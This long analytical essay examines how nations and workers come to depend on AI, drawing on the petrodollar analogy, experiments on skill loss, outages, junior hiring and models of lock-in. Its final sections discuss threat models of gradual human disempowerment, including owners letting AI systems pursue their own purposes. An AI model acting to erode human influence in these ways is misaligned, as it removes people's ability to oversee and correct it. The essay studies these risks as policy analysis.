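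The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, takes a middle position in an essay for Project Syndicate (2026). It calls the petrodollar "a template, not a prophecy". It argues that oil helped the dollar because production, payments and the investment of the proceeds reinforced one another, and it sees signs that AI could do the same. Companies are committing to buy compute for decades, as Anthropic did with a 20-year data-centre lease. More than 140 firms back a new dollar stablecoin, Open USD, and AI agents could use such coins to make payments without human help.

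The petrodollar template fits worst in how the proceeds are invested. Oil exporters lent many of their dollars to the United States. AI revenue goes straight to American companies, which AMRO counts as a source of strength for the dollar. This revenue does bring in export income, but a Thai firm that pays OpenAI buys dollars and immediately hands them over, so no foreigner ends up saving in dollars. AMRO expects stablecoin reserves to provide the demand for Treasuries instead, and that demand again depends on how long people hold the coins.

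AMRO and Agarwala also disagree about whether a government is directing this process. AMRO thinks none is, while Agarwala calls it an explicit aim of American policy, citing the White House's case for the GENIUS Act. The US government is promoting both dollar stablecoins and AI exports, but it had not linked the two policies in the Gulf chip agreements, which was Girishankar's complaint.

### What other countries could lose

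Agarwala's main worry is that countries will lose control of their monetary systems one purchase at a time. A bank might adopt a foreign model to detect fraud, then another to decide who gets a loan, and store its data on a foreign cloud. Dollar stablecoins are a second danger because their issuers can freeze them. Tether has frozen about $4.2 billion since its launch, and in March 2026 Circle, another issuer, froze coins belonging to sixteen businesses without a court order. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze coins. Under the compute-dollar, the US government could threaten the Abu Dhabi company's chips and its payments together.

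Agarwala is less convincing in arguing that cloud companies' dollar billing ties AI users to the dollar more tightly than oil did. A billing currency is easy to change, and Amazon and Microsoft already let many foreign customers pay for cloud services in their own currencies. A start-up in Jakarta that paid in rupiah would escape the exchange-rate risk, but its provider could still cut it off, so control over AI does not depend on the dollar.

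The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Le Monde diplomatique, sees American offers of "sovereign AI" as a third stage of US power, after dollar diplomacy and oil diplomacy. Under dollar diplomacy in the early twentieth century, American loans to Latin American countries could come with control over their customs revenue. By 1912 the New York bank Brown Brothers controlled customs collection in Nicaragua. Morozov's comparison overstates how helpless most buyers of AI are, since a government can also use Chinese models or run open ones itself. But it may describe control over AI better than the reserve-currency comparison does. The bank's power over Nicaragua came from a contract with one country and did not depend on how many others had borrowed from it.

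### What would count as an AI privilege

Jiang and colleagues put the dollar's exorbitant privilege at about $270 billion a year. An AI counterpart would be how much more foreigners pay for American AI than they would in a competitive market, because they have no equally good alternative.

Company revenue is a poor substitute for this figure, but it sets an upper limit on what the company could be earning from such a premium. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The data firm Sacra puts that year's total at $4.585 billion, so customers abroad paid roughly $1.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic took in $16.956 billion. At that rate, if the foreign share stayed the same, about $23 billion a year would come from abroad.

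| Measure | Amount per year | Compared with the dollar's $270 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign revenue, 2025 | $1.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's foreign revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $23 billion | 8% |
| The same, if a fifth of the price is a premium | $4.5 billion | 1.7% |
| Nvidia's profit on sales billed abroad, year to January 2025 | $39 billion | 14% |

The one-fifth figure in the third row is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the premium. Most of what customers pay covers costs. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. The US government, by contrast, spends almost nothing to make a Treasury bill attractive to foreigners.

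Adding up the revenue of several AI companies would also count some money more than once. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. A Thai customer's payment can therefore appear first in OpenAI's revenue and then in Microsoft's.

A real premium is easiest to see at Nvidia, which made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, with about 53 per cent of its sales billed outside the United States. The $39 billion in the table assumes that these foreign sales were as profitable as the rest and counts all the profit on them as a premium. This overstates the premium for that year, because Nvidia would earn some profit even with strong competitors, and some chips billed to Asian addresses end up in American data centres. But Nvidia's sales have grown greatly since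 then, so its premium could now be much larger. The premium goes to shareholders, some of them foreign, while the dollar's privilege directly lowers the US government's borrowing costs.

On these figures, the financial privilege from AI is still well below the dollar's, though it is growing quickly. Company accounts also don't measure the power that comes from use. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, far more than the foreign share of revenue. After the June 2026 order, the US government's control over Claude also brought it non-financial benefits: early access to Anthropic's important new models and a share of the company's computing power for testing.

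## Experiments and outages that show what people can do without AI

A hospital that loses its AI model can switch to another model or rely on its own staff, so its outside option depends partly on what those staff can do without AI. Staff who use AI may never learn a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them, or they may lose a skill through lack of practice. Even if staff keep their skills, the hospital may reorganise around AI, for example by booking more patients than they could see without it.

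AI can make its users easier to threaten even if they lose no skill. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week alone and 13 with AI. Losing the AI would reduce their output by 3 tasks a week, which is the gap between V and V° in Clayton and colleagues' terms. If years of relying on AI reduce what the programmer can do alone to 8 tasks, the loss rises to 5.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of millions of conversations show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. Experiments can test what people could do without AI, but they have at most about a thousand participants and mostly study students and beginners.

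### Experiments that take AI away from learners

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the experiment involved four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group during practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam.

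The exam compared these students with others who had practised without AI, so it shows that they learned less from practice, but not that they lost a skill they already had. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so they had little reason to practise more.

Experienced adults can also learn less with AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 17 per cent lower, by the paper's calculation, in a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards.

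The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. This gap matters because programmers need that skill both to check AI's code and to work without AI. But an experienced programmer could probably learn Trio from its manual in a few days, so the loss in this case would be easy to repair.

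*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 people in total, in which participants using AI lost access to it without warning. In the first trial, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that had the answers, and then on three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems.

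That result exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying its answers. The second trial avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76 per cent against 89).

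People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group's drop in performance probably has other causes. The group had less practice and may have made less effort, especially as their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. Their trials are good evidence of a short-term drop in performance, but did not test anyone even a day later.

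### When AI helps people learn

In the Turkish school, students whose chatbot gave hints did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice sessions, with no detectable difference in the exam. The researchers assigned students to the two chatbots at random, so this is strong evidence that changing how a chatbot gives help can remove much of the harm.

AI can also leave people better at working without it. Fan reviews a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another trial, with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved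 by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

Some studies find that using AI neither harms people's skills nor improves them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it, with no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. Similarly, a consultant who can analyse data only with AI may simply return to their old level of ability without it. That could still be a serious problem for an employer that had come to depend on the AI-assisted work.

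| Study | Participants | Help from AI | Time of test without AI | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students, across all groups | Ordinary chatbot | After practice | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same experiment | Hints | After practice | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Coding assistant | Immediately | 17% lower |
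| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 585 adults | Answers on request | Immediately | 71% correct, against 77% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | General assistant | Soon after, and a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |

Many researchers conclude, plausibly, that people keep learning if they ask AI for explanations and stop learning if they ask it for answers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on chatbot design, because participants chose how to use the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, four programmers who let AI write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took just two and a half minutes longer. Those seven may have been more curious to begin with.

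Liu and colleagues' second trial shows how misleading it can be to compare people by how they chose to use AI. Participants who asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people who had access to AI and reported not using it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although neither group had help. That gap must be due to chance or to differences between the people in each group, which could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

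The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not. More usefully, the study found that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did without it. An employer that judges its readiness for an outage by its staff's current AI-assisted output could overestimate that readiness too.

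Signs of this also appear outside experiments. Fan describes data on 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. FutureEd identifies the study as a working paper from June 2026 and cautions that it does not settle how much AI is harming learning. Schools also changed in other ways over the same years, but a general decline in teaching would not explain why unsupervised results improved.

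### Doctors who already had the skill

The most widely cited evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas during colonoscopy. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This is about six fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every hundred, although the statistical margin runs from fewer than two to more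 than ten.

This before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become less skilled.

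Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Across 5,013 examinations, they found no significant difference between the first and last periods in the detection of polyps of at least 5 millimetres. This is a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

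| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it for other patients | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and for most of them the last period began well over a year after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

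Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse on patients they examine without AI during periods when they use it for other patients, then recover once they stop using it. If so, a hospital's detection rate would drop when it lost its AI, then rise again without the doctors being retrained. Nobody has tested this by following the same doctors through all four situations in the table.

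### What evidence on relearning would show

None of these studies can show that a loss is permanent. A drop measured ten minutes after people lose AI might disappear by the next morning, or it might grow over years of daily use. Barcaui's test after 45 days shows that a difference in knowledge can last for weeks, but not how quickly the students who knew less could have caught up.

Psychologists have measured how easily people regain knowledge since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables, forgot them and timed how long it took to learn them again. The proportion of effort saved is

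savings = 1 − (time to relearn ÷ time to learn originally)

If a radiologist needed 1,000 hours of practice to learn to read a type of scan, then lost the ability and needed 100 hours to regain it, the savings in relearning time would be 90 per cent. A colleague who trained entirely with AI and never learned to read the scan alone might need the full 1,000 hours, as well as a teacher who can still read it without AI. Letting experienced staff lose skills may therefore do less lasting damage than failing to train new staff, even if both groups perform equally badly when the AI first becomes unavailable.

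A better trial would randomly assign experienced workers to use AI or work without it for a year. Researchers would test everyone without AI at the start, then withdraw it at the end of the year and test them again on the first day, after a month and after six months. If the AI group caught up within a week, lost skill would cause only brief harm in a cut-off. If the group was still behind after six months of practice, that would be evidence of lasting skill loss. The trial would be expensive, and in medicine it might be wrong to withhold a tool that helps patients.

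The results could also depend on the kind of AI. The Turkish school used a model from 2023, and Shen and Tamkin's assistant answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which can do the work without the user thinking of questions. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that pooled research on earlier technologies counts against the idea that tools generally make people less capable.

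### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do much of the flying but can disconnect without warning. American rules generally require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. They must also practise flying by hand in simulators, including recovering from a stall.

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the computers usually did, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. If AI users are similar, a surgeon's manual skills may last longer than a programmer's understanding of a large system.

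Few employers that use AI have similar rules. Aviation regulators can require practice because every pilot needs a licence and simulators let pilots make mistakes safely. A law firm that required practice without AI would have to pay its staff to work more slowly some of the time, while its competitors might not.

### What happened during bans and outages

When a government or a technical fault removes AI from everyone at once, researchers can study the effects without the results being skewed by who chose to give it up. The best-studied case began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italian programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, which found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the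 quantity or quality of their work, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers in the study produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

This is weak evidence about dependence today. ChatGPT was four months old, so nobody had relied on it for long, and Italians could bypass the block with software that hid their location. Programmers now use AI agents that do far more of their work than ChatGPT did then.

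There have been many interruptions since then, but they have produced more complaints than measurements. On 10 June 2025 ChatGPT failed for about ten hours. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes a user who wrote, "Suddenly ChatGPT goes down and I no longer know how to work." *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* studied Reddit discussions of an outage in December 2024 and found signs of practical and emotional reliance, though people who calmly carried on working had less reason to post.

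Counts of complaints are also a poor measure of dependence on AI. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* says that users reported problems with Claude 314,996 times in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2025. More users file more complaints even if each depends on Claude no more than before. We can learn little from the June 2026 shutdown about working without AI, because customers could switch to other models.

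A better study would use records that employers already have. A company could compare the output of heavy and light AI users during a ten-hour outage, then check whether the heavy users produced less than they did before they had AI. If their output fell only to the old level, that would indicate that they had lost just the tool's help. A larger drop might mean that they had lost skill, or just that they had spent the day waiting for the service to return.

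### Work that depends on AI when people keep their skills

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without AI chatbots and record each time they wanted one. The participants put off tasks, accepted rougher writing and underestimated how long work would take. Several avoided asking colleagues for help because they did not want to be a nuisance, though some who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

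The researchers interpret these difficulties as a sign that people had reorganised their work rather than lost skill. That fits most of the diary entries, since someone who has planned a week around fast answers will struggle without them even if they can still do the work. But one programmer in the study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and a student said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT. The study didn't test anyone's ability, so we can't tell whether these judgements were accurate.

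Some people avoid working without AI even when researchers pay them to do it. In an early pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, about 35 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, started a trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI.

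These refusals show that people prefer to work with AI, not that they cannot work without it. In METR's earlier trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20 per cent in early 2025, so people may want a tool that does not save them time. The refusals also make the effect of losing AI harder to measure, since the people who depend on it most are probably the least willing to join a trial.

A company may find it harder to go back to working without AI than its individual workers do. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) reports on a company where AI increased productivity and, over time, raised expectations of how fast people should work. Using data on more than 100,000 programmers, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimates that successive AI coding tools raised the number of code changes they made by 180 per cent, but releases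 by only 30 per cent. If those gains disappeared and nobody had lost any skill, code changes would fall by 64 per cent from their new level and releases by 23 per cent. A company that had promised its customers the higher number of releases would struggle to deliver them, even though its programmers were as skilled as before.

AI may also weaken the habit of asking colleagues. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab. Twenty per cent said they habitually turned to AI instead of colleagues, and 49 per cent said teammates came to them less often because those teammates asked AI first. BetterUp sells coaching, so it has a reason to highlight such problems. Workers could still ask colleagues during an outage, but a newcomer might not know whom to ask.

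### Entry-level hiring as a route to lost skill

People can also fail to learn a skill because nobody hires them to practise it. Junior staff often do routine work while learning from more experienced colleagues. If AI does that work more cheaply, employers have less reason to hire juniors, although they will still need experienced people later.

Fan cites early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer juniors. One of the studies, by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, finds that junior employment fell at these companies relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025, using American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.

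These are correlations, and AI is only one possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole company, which partly addresses this. But a company might still have had reasons other than AI to cut junior programmers before junior salespeople.

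Fortune (2025) reports on a Danish study that found much smaller effects. The study linked workers' use of chatbots to employment records and found that, on average, chatbots saved 3 per cent of working time and had a negligible effect on hours and pay. It predates the coding agents of 2026, and an average across all workers could hide a fall in the hiring of young ones.

Even if AI is reducing junior hiring, the effect on what companies can do without AI will take years to appear. Suppose a software company stops hiring juniors in 2026, and a junior needs eight years to become a senior engineer. If the company lost AI in 2027, it would still have nearly all its senior engineers. By 2034, some of them would have retired with nobody trained to replace them, and if the company resumed hiring juniors then, the first would not become senior engineers until 2042. It could hire senior engineers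 from competitors in the meantime, unless those competitors had also stopped training juniors.

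## Arguments that human dependence on AI could become irreversible

Some researchers argue that whole societies could lose the ability to reverse their dependence on AI, even if most people wanted to. By contrast, a software company that stopped hiring junior engineers could start again and have new senior engineers about eight years later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the worst case as one in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of society and every realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, a country that could not manage without AI but could still decide what to use it for would be dependent but not disempowered.

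### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and striking, and partly because these institutions need human work, taxes and cooperation.
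3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already have some incentives to harm people, and AI would help them act on those incentives more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good.

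In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Businesses serve ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. If output grew tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share fell from 60 to 12 per cent, workers' total income would double, from 60 to 120. They might feel better off, but businesses would have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

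States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas themselves.

The fifth premise matters most for irreversibility because it suggests that fixing a problem in one area can cause harm in another. A government could protect people's buying power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then get their income from a state that no longer needed their money and could threaten to stop the payments.

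The second premise has reasonable historical support, since governments have often extended education and political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. The third is an extrapolation. No state has ever run without its people's work, so nobody has observed what happens to voting or public services when a state no longer needs that work.

### The comparison with oil states

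In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 per cent less than the employee costs. In their scenario, companies stop hiring juniors and then cut one layer of staff after another, because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. They accept that regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow this down.

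Their political argument is that governments and companies invest in people largely because productive people make them money. If AI earns the money instead, that reason disappears, and governments and companies will stop investing in people, as some rentier states do. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, so it has less need to tax its citizens. AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it does not run out and could replace the officials and soldiers whom oil states still need.

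The record of oil states is more mixed than the comparison suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. For Oman this is wrong. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Autocrats have ruled both countries since the 1970s or earlier. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. This supports Drago and Laine's argument more than it seems to, since AI surveillance and weapons could make revolt much harder.

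Oil has not always weakened democracy either. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. The economists Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after oil discoveries, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally promote dictatorship. Critics replied that there was a harmful effect after about 1980.

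Rich democracies adopting AI today look more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea, so the evidence from oil states gives them some reassurance. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and still needs its people to work, so we cannot infer from its example how a democracy would fare if it needed hardly any workers.

### Dependence on controllers and dependence on AI systems

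These arguments combine two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that most people will come to depend on whoever controls AI. The second is that everyone, including the controllers, will come to depend on AI systems.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, focuses mainly on those who control AI. Leading AI companies could harm a country by denying it access to critical software, much as a national strike would. Wealthy and powerful people would no longer need workers, so they would have less reason to pay for schools or accept democratic limits. In this account, a small group ends up with more power than anyone has now. Carvalho presents the worst version as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to prepare for.

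Everyone can depend on AI systems even if no group holds power over them through those systems. Suppose a country has forty insurers, all of which use AI to set prices and settle claims. They buy from twenty suppliers, and some run open-weight models on their own machines, so any of them could change supplier within a month and no single company or foreign government could cut them all off. But none still employs anyone who can price a policy without AI or tell whether the AI's prices are sensible, so they cannot stop using it.

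More competition between suppliers protects the insurers if one supplier raises prices or ends access. It does not restore the insurers' skills, and may make matters worse by making AI cheaper. Sterling's users could move to the dollar, but people who depend on AI in general, rather than on one supplier, have only their own abilities to fall back on.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed published reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that the few dozen people running the main governments and AI companies would see the danger coming, especially if they had truthful AI advisers, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. In what its author calls rough notes, it offers a guess that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration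 of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

The reply also describes the strongest scenario against its own position. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt those companies' models. Owners who let AI pursue its own purposes gain ground on more careful owners, then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The careful owners hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

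Formal authority may also outlast real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although the King has no say in how the government spends it. But British monarchs lost their power through civil war, an execution and a forced change of ruler, so the example gives little support to the idea that rulers would lose their power without a fight.

### How going back becomes expensive

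Returning to work without AI is easiest while people still have the skills for it. Experiments have found that using AI can reduce how well people perform without it, though the effect has not appeared in every setting and has not yet been shown over years. Next, an organisation drops the procedures it would need in an outage, such as paper forms, because maintaining them costs money and nobody uses them. It then reorganises around AI. A publisher, for example, hires fewer editors and promises deadlines it can meet only with AI.

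Older technologies show that dependence can be reversed if enough of the old method survives. In 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation, the US Naval Academy resumed the lessons in navigating by the stars that it had dropped years earlier. It still had books, instruments and people able to teach. By contrast, banks that gave up telex no longer have a network to go back to.

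*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes how an organisation could get stuck automating work. A company whose staff have few skills in working with AI gains little from designing jobs around human judgement, so it automates, and its staff then learn even less. A company that starts with skilled staff moves in the opposite direction. In this model, the first company can escape through a large investment in training, a subsidy for better job design, or a regulation that requires it. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, reaches a similar result for people's ability to find new ways of working. AI use can reduce that ability, which then stays low even after people use AI less, but AI that helps people explore has the opposite effect.

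Competition can prevent a company from giving up AI unless its rivals do too. Suppose AI cuts law firms' cost per case from 100 to 70, and competition brings the price down to 75. A firm that gives up AI to keep its lawyers in practice loses 25 on every case. If a regulator made all firms handle one case in five without AI, their average cost would rise to 76, and they could raise prices to cover it. Airlines can afford to keep pilots in practice partly because their competitors must do so too. Such a rule would work less well for firms with foreign rivals outside the regulator's reach.

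A company may also keep using AI because it remains the better choice. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) offers a proof that a company minimising its costs will not return to a human worker once AI is cheaper after allowing for risk. The proof assumes the worker's costs stay fixed and switching is almost free. If the worker learns new skills, the AI becomes riskier or the law changes, the company may return to the worker. This is a weaker kind of irreversibility than lock-in, where leaving is expensive.

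| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills | Experiments with mixed results, mostly short | Tests after years of use, followed by relearning |
| Organisations drop manual procedures | Cases from older technologies | Records of what AI users have dropped |
| Organisations redesign work around AI | Early reports of faster output and higher expectations | Cases of companies trying to go back |
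| Competitors beat those who stop using AI | Economic reasoning and models | A measured case |
| Institutions stop serving people | A disputed comparison with oil states | Any state that does not need its people's work |
| Nobody can restore human influence | None | This step is conjecture |

### Two models of skill loss

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, shows how a population could get stuck using AI even if no supplier had power over its members. In the model, the value of work done without AI equals the person's skill, a number between 0 and 1. Work done with AI has the same value, b, whoever does it. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use, and people tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

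A population of experts takes up AI only if b is greater than 1. Once everyone has lost their skill, however, a person who tries working alone starts near zero and may give up before recovering. Others follow only if such people's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. When people respond only weakly to differences in results, this means that b must fall below

ρ/(1+ρ)

where ρ is higher when people relearn quickly compared with how often they change their way of working. If ρ is 0.4, people go back only when AI is worth less than 0.29. Between 0.29 and 1, a population that uses AI keeps using it, and a population of experts keeps working without it. Everyone could therefore go on using AI that is worth less than a third of what an expert produces alone.

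A short period of cheap AI can be enough to lock in dependence. In one set of Lambiotte's simulations, a few people switch at random, and the value of AI rises from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while before returning to 0.6. The tipping point is a rise lasting about 16 time units, or 16 weeks if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week. If skills faded half as fast, it would be about 23 weeks. Keeping some people who work without AI may help reverse dependence, since in the model their skill does about three times as much to bring the population back as the same amount of skill among AI users.

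The model leaves out employers, training courses and laws, and assumes that people do not think ahead and that experts get no more from AI than beginners do. It therefore shows that lock-in is possible without a monopoly, but not that any real profession is close to lock-in.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a bleaker conclusion by assuming that people learn more slowly the less they know. In their equations, someone who starts with no skill initially improves about 25 times more slowly than someone with half the maximum. Lambiotte assumes the opposite, that people improve fastest when they have the most to learn. Evidence since Ebbinghaus shows that relearning takes less time than learning, which counts against Park and colleagues' assumption for people who once had a skill.

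Their data are also weak. They treat the Turkish students' lower exam results as lost skill, although those students had only learned less. They also fit the model to mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as the measure of technology use, which provides almost no evidence about chatbots. By their measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold for a collapse in human ability in March 2023. Their advice to make people do a fifth of tasks without AI is sensible, but their estimate that this would preserve 92 per cent more ability comes from a simulation.

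### Property, votes and resistance

People may keep their rights after the economy stops needing their work. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that the state still needs those workers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would own the AI systems and receive the income they earned. Even if AI systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give it to people. This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it is much weaker for people who own nothing, as the paper accepts. The arrangement would also make everyone depend more on the state's willingness to protect property, since a worker who loses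 their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may not be able to.

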